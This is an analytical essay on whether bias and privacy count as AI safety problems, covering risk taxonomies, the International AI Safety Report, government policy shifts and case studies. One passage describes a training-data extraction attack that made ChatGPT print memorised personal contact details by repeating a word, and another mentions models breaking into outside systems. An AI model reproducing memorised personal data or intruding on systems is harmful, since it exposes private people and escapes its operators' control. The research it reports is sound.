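Until about 2021, researchers could think of safety, fairness and privacy problems as belonging to different systems, such as a robot that broke a vase, a program that scored defendants unfairly and a hospital database that leaked. Language models made that separation hard to maintain. A single model trained to predict text can be used to answer questions, screen job applicants or write code. In reply to a typed request, it may repeat a stereotype, reveal a stranger's phone number or give the recipe for a poison. Developers could test for all three in the same way, and they came to call all of this work "safety".

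### Lists of harms from language models

The practice of treating fairness and privacy as part of safety began under the label "ethical and social risks". In *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (2021), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind described 21 risks in six groups. The first group covered discrimination, toxic language, and poorer performance for some languages and social groups. The second, "information hazards", included privacy risks. The other four covered misinformation, malicious use, people's interactions with chatbots, and damage to jobs and the environment.

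"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted accidents by the mistake in the design, while Weidinger and colleagues sorted risks mostly by how they affect people, which made it easy to put discrimination and leaked data on one list. They also distinguished between privacy lost when a model leaks a fact it has memorised and privacy lost when it correctly guesses something about a person who was never in the training data. They warned that remedies can conflict. Filtering out toxic language, for example, may make a model worse at the dialects of minority groups because the filters misclassify ordinary speech as abuse.

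OpenAI used the word "safety" for a similar list in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model, has a chapter on "observed safety challenges" that covers bias and privacy alongside weapons, cyberattacks and the possibility of a model seeking power. Seven years earlier, the company had announced a paper that set bias and privacy aside.

### The International AI Safety Report in 2025 and 2026

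In November 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England issued a declaration that singled out risks from "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable systems, but also recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The summit also led to a scientific report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), was published in January 2025 and included methods for reducing bias among the technical defences against the risks of general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published a year later, has no heading for bias or privacy.

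*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) listed the risks in the first edition a week after that edition came out. The table shows Dobbe's list beside the 2026 headings.

| Kind of risk | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | The same four, in slightly different words |
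| Malfunctions | Reliability; **bias**; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; **privacy**; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

Of the 13 risks from 2025, seven kept a heading and six lost theirs, while human autonomy gained one. No heading moved from one kind of risk to another. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged the change in a footnote that lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the earlier edition covered.

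The 2025 edition classified bias as a malfunction, which suggests that a biased model is failing to do its job. That description fits a chatbot that insults people better than it fits COMPAS, because whether COMPAS was malfunctioning depended on whether one accepted Northpointe's test or ProPublica's. The edition classified privacy as a systemic risk, meaning one that comes from widespread use. This is broader than the question about training data in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

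Some of this material remains in the 2026 edition under other headings. Bengio and colleagues discuss sexual images made without the subject's consent, which violate her privacy, as criminal misuse. They also observe that models do worse in languages less common in their training data. Weidinger and colleagues had listed this as a harm to speakers of those languages, but the 2026 edition presents it as a limitation of the technology, in the chapter on what AI can do.

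In his foreword, Bengio explained that after extensive consultation the team had narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues said that policymakers most need help where scientific understanding is thinnest, and that other bodies, including a new United Nations scientific panel, could consider the broader concerns. Amodei had defended his own paper's scope with much the same appeal to a division of labour.

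Thin evidence is not a very clear dividing line between the risks Bengio and colleagues kept and those they left out. They wrote that there is now robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of cybersecurity vulnerabilities, yet they kept both. They also kept job losses, which are as broad a social effect as discrimination. Privacy might also have qualified as an emerging risk, because an AI agent that reads a woman's email to book her flights sees things that earlier chatbots saw only if she typed them in.

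*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in May 2025, between the two editions, is harder to classify. It builds on the first edition but covers only technical research. It describes safe AI as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure", and divides the work into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after release. Neither fairness nor privacy has its own division, so whether they fall within the scope depends on what "trustworthy" means. In a 2023 framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, safety, fairness and privacy protection are separate qualities that a trustworthy system must have. Both subjects are within the scope if the *Consensus* uses the word in that sense, but not if it means something closer to "dependable".

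### The case for absorption

The people who wanted bias and privacy under safety had good practical reasons. An engineer who already sends a model thousands of hostile prompts to see whether it will help make a weapon can easily add pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's name, to test for bias. Testing for only one of these problems can even do damage. The *GPT-4 System Card* notes that training a model to refuse requests can make bias worse, for example if it refuses to write abuse about one group but agrees to write it about another. Some versions of the model had also hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote, which a safety team that never looked at fairness would have counted as a success.

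A method developed for safety does not necessarily improve fairness, however. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model on people's judgements of its answers, an approach that grew out of the safety research Amodei had described in 2017. They reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) that, when told to be respectful, the new model produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than its predecessor GPT-3, but that it was not significantly better on two standard tests of bias.

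Funding and law provide a stronger argument for treating fairness and privacy as part of safety. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models, which later became its AI Safety Institute. A researcher who studied bias could hope for a share of that money only if bias counted as a safety problem. The European Union's AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights, but as Dobbe explains, its articles are built around compliance with product safety standards. If a regulator can handle equal treatment as a property of a product, it can enforce that right through inspections and penalties.

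An American executive order shows both what this approach can achieve and how it can go wrong. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy, describes President Biden's order of October 2023 as covering privacy, algorithmic discrimination and disruption to jobs. In the text on GovInfo, the American government's publishing site, "safe and secure" is the first of eight principles, and civil rights and privacy have separate principles. The drafters put the subjects under one title but kept them distinct. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, which ended its provisions on discrimination and privacy along with those on safety.

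There is also a moral argument for treating fairness and privacy as part of safety. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, a defendant kept in jail by a wrong risk score and a woman whose film ratings reveal that she is a lesbian have all been hurt by a system that somebody else designed. It would be odd for safety research to cover only the first. An advantage of Weidinger and colleagues' way of sorting harms is that researchers can ask how many people each harm affects, and how badly, without first deciding which research community it belongs to.

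### Dobbe's response to the 2025 edition

Dobbe thought the 2025 edition had not solved the problem by listing bias and privacy. He works in system safety, a branch of engineering that has for decades dealt with dangerous systems run by software. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the discipline, defines it as managing hazards through analysis, design and management procedures. She argues that an engineer can judge whether a system is safe only by examining all its parts working together in the setting where people use it. These parts include operators, work instructions and the organisation's aims.

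The glossary of the 2025 edition defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". It defines a system as one or more models combined with components such as an interface or a content filter, and does not include people among the components. Dobbe objected that anyone who draws a system's boundary this way will overlook remedies outside it, such as training staff, changing a procedure or banning a use.

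Dobbe's central complaint is that this confuses safety with reliability. A part is reliable if it does what it is supposed to do, which a tester can measure on a model in isolation. He took from Leveson the point that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Face recognition has become more accurate, but an accurate system does more harm than an inaccurate one when someone uses it to marginalise a group. AI weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flight crews can cope because they get live measurements and have trained for sudden changes.

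The face recognition example complicates the view that fairness means equal accuracy. The obvious remedy for software that fails on darker skin is to train it on more varied pictures. But if the police use the software to identify members of a persecuted minority, that remedy makes the persecution more efficient.

Tests on a model can miss unfairness for a more ordinary reason. Let *e* be the proportion of answers a model gets wrong and *c* the proportion of those mistakes that human reviewers catch. The proportion of wrong answers that reach the public is

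*e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose the model is wrong in 4% of its answers in both English and Tagalog. The company's reviewers read English and catch three-quarters of the mistakes in it, so 1% of the answers English speakers get are wrong. None of the reviewers reads Tagalog, so the rate for Tagalog speakers stays at 4%, four times as high. Working on the model's fairness score can't close this gap, because the model already passes a test of equal error rates with a perfect score.

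Dobbe overstates how far the 2025 edition equates safety with reliability. He quotes its conclusion that no current method can "reliably prevent even overtly unsafe actions", but "reliably" there describes the methods of prevention, not the model. The edition also devotes whole categories to malicious use and systemic risk, and most of the harms in them do not depend on a model being unreliable. Dobbe concedes that the glossary leaves room for a broader view, since it mentions use for nefarious purposes. His criticism is fairer to the chapter on remedies, which by his account deals primarily with technical ones, even though the edition includes privacy and the environment among the risks.

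Dobbe's objection about intentions was stronger. The 2025 edition introduces malfunctions, including bias, as problems that can cause serious harm even when users intend none. Dobbe asked whose intentions matter. Ordinary users can't be expected to spot an inherent fault, but developers can foresee the effects of a known one, so he thought they should be responsible. This argument is also a problem for the definition of an accident in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which excludes harm that the designer foresaw. A company that measures its model's bias, publishes the figure and releases the model anyway has foreseen the harm. Better testing for bias would therefore move bias out of the category that Amodei and colleagues made the subject of safety research.

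Dobbe's last argument is against general-purpose AI. Leveson writes that software suffers from a "curse of flexibility". Steel and concrete limit what a builder can attempt, but a programmer can always add another layer, until nobody understands what the software should or should not do. Dobbe regards large language models as the extreme case. Developers take the model as given and add filters and further training, and outside firms then build products on it, with little involvement from people who know the hospital or school where it will run. Because a safety requirement can be stated only for a particular use, he concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is close to a contradiction in terms, and that simpler, purpose-built systems are often the better choice where lives depend on them.

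Fairness supports his argument more than he claims. If the right criterion changes with the use, as Chouldechova thought, nobody can certify a model as fair before deciding what it is for. But fairness also counts against his remedy. COMPAS was a single-purpose tool, far simpler than any language model, yet it led to the best-known fairness dispute of the past decade. A simpler system is easier to examine, but people still have to decide which criterion it should meet.

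A test on the model can still be useful even if it leaves things out. A hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot is safe for its Tagalog-speaking patients needs to hire reviewers who can read Tagalog, but it also needs to know how often the model gets Tagalog wrong. Dobbe's own position allows for such tests, since he wants engineers to derive requirements for each part from the needs of the whole system.

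He also complained that the 2025 edition did not discuss how complete its list of risks was or how the list had been chosen. The changes in 2026 support his complaint. The 2026 edition dropped six headings, and Bengio's foreword does not explain who had asked for this in the consultation. Supporters of system safety were involved in the edition. Dobbe was one of its informal reviewers, and Shalaleh Rismani, one of its core writers, had written with him about analysing hazards in AI systems. The edition also included a section on "societal resilience", meaning measures such as stronger infrastructure that help a society to absorb the failures of AI. Its remedies therefore extended well beyond the model, although they were meant for a shorter list of harms.

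### Safety on whose terms

In July 2023, the journal Science published "AI safety on whose terms?", an editorial by Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led the White House science office. They argued that no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which risks count and whose values a safe system should conform to. Lazar and Nelson considered the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and called for a sociotechnical one. They also pointed out that large AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

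This objection applies whether safety agendas exclude fairness and privacy or absorb them. A company that adds bias to its list of safety problems has still decided for itself what bias means and how much of it is acceptable, and it can later remove bias from the list. Lazar and Nelson were less clear about who should decide instead. Consulting more people does not resolve the conflict between fairness criteria and may well reveal further disagreements, but it can give the people affected by the errors a say in which errors to prefer.

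A workshop on sociotechnical AI safety at Stanford University that November tried to bring the two fields together on more equal terms. Two Stanford centres and Lazar's laboratory at the Australian National University invited safety researchers and people who worked on fairness, accountability and transparency. The participants discussed how to make AI safety more inclusive and whether its concepts were too simple, and they suggested research directions. The workshop's name still made safety the main subject, with "sociotechnical" as a modifier. The two-day meeting also had no control over what laboratories tested or what governments funded.

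The AI Now Institute's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, argued that AI companies had changed the meaning of "safety" for their own convenience. It described how engineers of nuclear and defence systems work to risk thresholds, the levels of danger that a society has agreed to tolerate. In civil aviation, for instance, the usual target for a catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion flight hours. AI developers have no such agreed figure. Khlaaf and West accused them of "safety revisionism", by which they meant replacing established methods and terms with vague ones and justifying a higher tolerance for risk by appealing to an arms race and to speculative threats to humanity.

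Their main worry was the military use of language models, and their argument applies only partly to fairness. Traditional safety engineering developed around death, injury and damage, so returning to its vocabulary would not by itself add discrimination to the harms it covers. The useful idea for fairness is a public threshold for how much bias is tolerable. When a laboratory reports that its new model is less biased than the last one, readers cannot tell whether the remaining bias is tolerable, and nobody outside the company has had the chance to say whether it is.

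### What a score and a refusal leave out

Fairness as model safety requires a number that a model can have before anyone knows what it will be used for. One common source is the Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022 and on which both Anthropic and OpenAI have reported results. In one question a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a taxi by phone, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using it. With no further information, the right answer is that one can't tell. For questions of this kind the bias score is

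*s* = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1].

Zero means no measured bias, and 1 means that the model always gives the stereotyped answer.

Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 900 questions out of 1,000, follows the stereotype in 80 and goes against it in 20. Its accuracy is 0.9 and the term in brackets is 0.6, so its score is 0.06. After the developer trains it to be more cautious, it answers "unknown" 990 times and follows the stereotype in the other ten. The term in brackets rises to 1, but the score falls to 0.01.

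For a chatbot this is an improvement, because the model gives fewer stereotyped answers. But an employer who asks the same model to choose between two applicants will not accept "unknown", and when the model does choose, it now follows the stereotype every time. The published score, which has improved by a factor of six, would falsely reassure her about those choices. The score leaves out everything that made the COMPAS case a dispute about fairness: a decision, the people it affects, a record of what happened to them, and an argument about which errors matter most.

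The treatment of privacy has narrowed in a similar way. Among the measures in the *GPT-4 System Card* is training the model to reject requests for personal information, but a model that refuses may still contain that information. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", for ever. After a while it began to print passages from its training data instead, some of which contained people's contact details. With about $200 worth of queries they recovered more than 10,000 passages. Differential privacy would have limited the memorising itself, but made the model less capable.

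A model that never leaks private information can still violate privacy by inferring it, the second of Weidinger and colleagues' senses. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models Reddit users' public comments and asked them to guess details such as where the users lived and how much they earned. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. A company can train its chatbot to decline such requests, but someone with an openly available model can remove that safeguard.

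Other questions come up before the model has said anything, such as whether the people who wrote the training data agreed to this use, how long the company keeps conversations, and who may read them. Even a perfect refusal rate would not settle these questions. They were closer to the concerns in Russell and colleagues' 2015 agenda and to the complaint about data theft from Bender, Gebru and their co-authors.

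### How governments redrew the line

When Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the government promised that the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to a loss of human control. On 14 February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology renamed it the AI Security Institute. The department wrote in its announcement, *Tackling AI Security Risks to Unleash Growth and Deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

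Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said at the time that the institute's work would not change. If he was right, bias had never been a large part of that work, and the new name mainly made an existing priority official. The change of name still matters to researchers who had hoped for funding because bias counted as safety. The institute has kept its narrower focus. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the practices its staff consider most urgent for the most capable systems. The practices are to be worked out with the companies, without imposing requirements on them.

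In 2025 the United States government moved away from the word "safety" as well as "fairness". Wired reported in March that NIST had sent a new agreement to researchers who worked with the American AI Safety Institute, and had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. The earlier agreement had encouraged work on finding and correcting discrimination by race, gender, age or wealth. The new one gave priority to "reducing ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

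Britain dropped bias and kept most of what safety researchers cared about under a new name, while the American agency kept the word "bias" but changed its meaning. That July, the White House followed with an order on "maintaining unbiased AI systems", as Akin Gump's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI* describes it. Under the order, language models bought by federal agencies should be truthful and ideologically neutral. A model could meet that standard and still make twice as many mistakes about black applicants as about white ones, because the standard covers the opinions a model expresses, not the errors it makes about people.

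The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, continued in this direction. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: companies should monitor their models through internal controls, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the rest. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes a passage in which the controls are meant to monitor models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and keep them from breaking into other systems, with no mention of fairness or privacy.

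The omission is not surprising. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the pact deliberately light-touch, and it followed a series of incidents in which companies' models had broken into outside systems. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, written for an association of privacy professionals, took the voluntary pact as a sign that the United States would stay with self-regulation. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start".

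The word "like" lets companies add other areas, and some already test for bias voluntarily. But under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are working as intended. The auditor would examine fairness or privacy only where the company had chosen to have a control for it, and would judge that control by the company's own intentions.

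## Whether unfair or privacy-violating systems count as safety failures

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident by comparing a system's behavior with what its designer wanted, so the definition leaves out any harm the designer intended or accepted. Two other accounts of safety, one five months older than the paper and the other from 2025, start from the harm instead. Both cover more fairness and privacy problems, though how many more depends on the case.

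### Varshney's definition

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016), a researcher at IBM, wanted a definition of safety that would suit toys, highways and chemical plants as well as computer programs. He defined it as the reduction of both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity for people exceeds some threshold, so showing a dull story at the top of a news site is not a safety problem. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known, and uncertainty arises when they are unknown, for example because a hospital's patients differ in unrecorded ways from the people in the training data.

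Developers normally train a model to reduce risk alone. Let h be the model, x the information it receives about a case, h(x) its prediction, y the truth and L the cost of the result. The risk is the average cost over all cases,

R(h) = E[L(x, h(x), y)].

Varshney thought that ordinary training left out a good deal. Developers usually let L measure only how far the prediction is from the truth, although the same mistake may cost one person an afternoon and another her life. They also estimate the average from their training examples, which may be unlike the cases the model will meet. He therefore wrote θ for whatever the developer does not know, and R\*(θ) for the lowest risk that any model could reach if she did know it. One of his suggestions was to choose the h with the smallest value of

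max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R\*(θ)].

Suppose a hospital cannot tell whether its patients resemble the people in the training data. Model A will cause 2 units of harm if they do and 12 if they don't, while model B will cause 4 or 7. The least harm any model could cause is 2 units if they do and 5 if they don't. Model A might therefore cause 7 units more harm than necessary, and model B at most 2, so Varshney's rule selects model B. A developer who thought there was a 90% chance that the patients were similar, and averaged the harms using those odds, would choose model A because she would expect 3 units of harm from it and 4.3 from model B.

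That October, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) repeated the definition and added that developers could reduce risk and uncertainty through the people and procedures around a model as well as through its algorithm.

Varshney also made fairness part of safety. Engineers design a bridge to carry more than its expected load, and call the ratio between the two a safety factor. He proposed a similar factor to keep a protected group's risk of harm from being much worse than everyone else's. His formula divides the protected group's expected harm by the other group's and requires the result to be at least 4/5, a figure from American employment law, where regulators compare the rates at which groups get jobs. A minimum makes sense for jobs, but for harm it does the opposite of what he wanted, because it lets the protected group's harm grow without limit relative to the other group's. The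 rule he described in words needs a maximum, and the equivalent number is 1.25.

### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) later dropped both the test of intention and the threshold of severity. They proposed that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This defines a field of research rather than a failure, but the matching definition of a safety failure would be any harm that comes from building or using an AI system.

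Their argument has six steps.

1. A good concept of AI safety should explain what the field's recognised topics have in common, and it should help to reduce harm from AI.
2. What those topics have in common is the aim of reducing harm from AI.
3. A field that picks its projects and expert advisers only by how much harm they can prevent will prevent more harm than one that adds a further condition, such as a link to catastrophe or the use of engineering methods.
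4. The best concept of AI safety is therefore the project of reducing harm from AI.
5. Discrimination and breaches of privacy are harms from AI.
6. Research on discrimination and privacy is therefore AI safety research.

The opening premise is about which concept would be best to have, so it doesn't matter much that many people use the term more narrowly. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) is an example of the narrower use. Häggström, a mathematician who has written about both fields, described safety research as mainly about AI powerful enough to compete with humanity for control, and assigned bias and privacy to AI ethics. But he was reporting how researchers divide the work, and he called the difference mostly one of emphasis. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could accept his description and still want researchers to divide the work differently.

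Harding and Kirk-Giannini have good support for the second premise. Philosophers who ask whether an intelligent machine would seek power share few methods with engineers who write software to detect unusual inputs, and the obvious link between them is the wish to prevent harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also point out that hate speech and bomb-making instructions from language models have the same cause, since both were in the training text. A field confined to catastrophes would therefore study only half of that problem.

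The third premise is the weak one. A field that funds whatever prevents the most harm will do best only if its members can tell what that is. Nobody can say with much confidence whether to prefer 1,000 fewer wrongful loan refusals or a very slightly smaller chance of human extinction. Specialists who ignore such comparisons and concentrate on their own subject may achieve more, just as hospitals keep heart surgeons and skin doctors in separate departments although both want healthy patients. Harding and Kirk-Giannini considered a related worry, that work on catastrophes would lose its priority. They replied that it would lose only its *automatic* priority and would still come first if it deserved to. That is fair in principle, but deciding whether it deserves to come first requires the same difficult comparison.

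In practice, they want conferences to publish both kinds of research, laboratories to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams, and funders to support work with no stated link to catastrophe. Supporting these proposals requires only the weaker claim that researchers who study abusive language and researchers who study a model's inner workings can learn from each other.

### The objection that the definition is too wide

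In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) apply an idea from psychology to the word "safety", whose meaning they think has broadened as that of "bullying" did. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The word later spread to adults in offices and to acts that weren't repeated or intended. Safety engineers traditionally call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. People who write about AI now also count unjust social structures, existential risk and damage to users' moods as safety problems.

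Fearnley and Habli did not decide whether this was progress, but warned that a concept covering every issue could become "operationally meaningless". They quoted the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained after the Bletchley summit that governments had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". They also quoted the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine that the agency that protects American workers from injury also had to deal with discrimination and layoffs.

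Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipated the objection that their definition is trivial, and replied by listing work it excludes. Research on whether a company's power over people is legitimate, on compensating people after a system has injured them, or on new uses of AI that would improve political representation falls outside the definition because it does not aim to reduce harm. These examples show that the definition excludes some work, but the worry is that it gives little guidance on choosing among the work it includes. A funder with applications on biased hiring software and on AI-designed viruses could conclude from it only that both are eligible.

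Narrower definitions are no more useful to her, however. "Accidents" covers both broken vases and misdiagnosed patients, so she could not decide which work to pay for from the definition alone. Whichever definition she used, she would have to estimate how many people each project might protect and from what.

The objection has more force for an engineer who must certify that a product is safe. Fearnley and Habli saw a possible benefit in the wider concept for such work. Engineers in the nuclear and transport industries write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If "safety" might mean several things, the engineer has to state which harms she has considered and for whom. A wide concept is therefore workable, provided that nobody calls a system "safe" without specifying this. Fearnley and Habli also classed existential risk as an expansion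 of the original idea, so their account does not support including extinction in AI safety while excluding bias.

### A speech recogniser that fails on some dialects

The usual measure for speech recognisers is the word error rate, the number of words the program replaces, drops or adds, divided by the number the person said. Researchers at Stanford reported in 2020 that five commercial systems had an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the systems got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of the samples from Black speakers, compared with fewer than 2% of those from White speakers.

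Those systems are now out of date, as are the products from 2022 tested in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025). The study found average error rates of 20% for African American speakers and 15% for White speakers. Each group had only four speakers, so the exact figures mean little, and IBM's system did equally well for both groups. The study is more useful on causes, because every speaker read from the same word list, so vocabulary could not explain the gap. Many of the errors coincided with differences in pronunciation. For instance, if someone pronounces "pen" like "pin", the program may write "pin".

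The gap was still there in 2026. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine openly available models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine. The most accurate model, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.45% of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.79% for White speakers. Accuracy has improved greatly for both groups since 2020, but this model's error rate for Black speakers is about three times its rate for White speakers, compared with less than twice in the Stanford study.

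This fits the 2016 definition of an accident, because the designers want correct transcripts for everyone and the cause is distributional shift. Background noise, another kind of shift, can increase errors for some accents. When Ginjala and colleagues added a moderate amount, the same model's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell slightly for Canadian ones.

On Varshney's account, whether a speech recogniser's errors are a safety failure depends on what people use it for. He listed speech transcription among the uses of machine learning whose mistakes are too minor to count, much as Amodei and colleagues thought speech systems had limited potential to cause harm. But Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that recognition errors made African Americans feel "othered", which suggests that the mistakes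 matter to users, though a firm threshold for harm might still exclude that. The same errors would be harder to exclude in a clinic. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of medical transcription, describes systems that almost never transcribed the name of one heart drug correctly. More than 90% of the time, Google's and Amazon's systems missed or garbled sounds such as "mm-hm", which a patient may use to say yes.

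Varshney's safety factor favors OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 over Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, even though Black speakers would be better off with Qwen3. Whisper got 10.25% of words wrong for Black speakers and 9.42% for White speakers, so its ratio of 1.09 passes a limit of 1.25, while Qwen3 fails with 3.03. Ginjala and colleagues recommend that developers publish each group's error rate along with the ratio, which at least lets a buyer see which model works better for each group.

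Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition sets no threshold for how serious the harm must be, so work to reduce the errors counts as safety research whether the user is dictating a shopping list or a prescription.

### A health programme that predicted costs

Kroll and colleagues showed the limits of a good accuracy score using the example of software that ranked patients by their medical costs. The example comes from a 2019 study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, which examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large American hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a programme that gave them extra nursing and appointments. The software's makers had deliberately kept race out of the data.

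At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share of Black patients among those who qualified would rise from 17.7% to 46.5% if sicker Black patients below the cut-off replaced healthier White patients above it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off.

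They also trained new versions of the program that differed only in what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients ranked in the top 3% by the version that predicted costs, and 26.7% by the version that predicted flare-ups of chronic illness.

The error lay in the objective, so this counts as an accident. It also meets Varshney's definition, since missing out on care can do serious damage, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini's. The study also tests the idea that a program which only makes recommendations can do limited harm. Doctors decided whether to enrol most of the patients with high scores, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random from those with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the sickest patients at each score. The doctors had the patients' records but corrected very little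 of the bias.

These results are old, and they come from one program at one hospital, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out. Newer measurements are hard to get because companies seldom let outsiders see a program's inputs, predictions and results together. The law has changed more than the evidence. An American rule required hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to begin making reasonable efforts by 1 May 2025 to find and reduce discrimination in the tools they use for patient care.

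### A language model that repeats private data

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and selected 1,800 passages that the model seemed to have memorized. They confirmed that 604 of these appeared word for word in its training data, and 16 contained contact details for private individuals. GPT-2 is now obsolete, but a later attack that asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever showed that the problem persisted in the newer model.

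A language model can recite strangers' phone numbers because of its training objective. Developers train the model to predict the next piece of text, with a penalty of −ln *p* when it gave the correct continuation a probability of *p*. Suppose a document contains a seven-digit phone number. A model that has not memorised the number can only guess, with a one in ten chance for each digit, so its total penalty is 7 × ln 10, or about 16. A model that has memorised it has a penalty of zero. Training therefore rewards reproducing the number, even though no developer wants a chatbot that does this. In the vocabulary of 2016, this behaviour is a side effect and therefore an accident.

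Varshney's threshold applies to each leak separately. Leaking the phone number of a shop's front desk does no harm, but leaking the address of a woman hiding from a violent husband might get her killed. His emphasis on uncertainty is especially relevant here, because a developer who trains on billions of documents doesn't know what secrets they contain or who will look for them. Differential privacy helps because its limit holds for every possible record, so the developer doesn't need to know which ones are dangerous. VaultGemma showed in 2025 that developers can largely prevent these accidental leaks, but the resulting model is much less capable.

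Whether a privacy leak counts as an accident under the 2016 definition therefore depends on what developers expect. In 2021 few developers expected their models to output phone numbers. A company that trains a model without protection today knows roughly what to expect, so its leaks are no longer accidents, and neither is bias that it measured before release. Varshney's and Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definitions don't have this problem, because knowing about a harm doesn't reduce it.

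### A face database that works as intended

In January 2020 Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that a small company, Clearview AI, had copied more than three billion photographs from Facebook, YouTube and other sites. A police officer could upload a stranger's picture and get back other pictures of that person, with links to their sources. The people in the photographs had not agreed to this. Canada's privacy commissioners called it mass surveillance in 2021. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €30.5 million in September 2024, by which time the database held more than 30 billion images. In October 2025 a British tribunal ruled that UK data protection law applies to the company, reversing a 2023 decision.

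The face recognition software did well in NIST's accuracy tests. If it matches the wrong face and the police arrest an innocent man, that is an accident, since neither the company nor the police wanted it. When it finds the right face, nothing has gone wrong from the owner's point of view. Improving the software's accuracy would therefore reduce accidents but worsen the loss of privacy.

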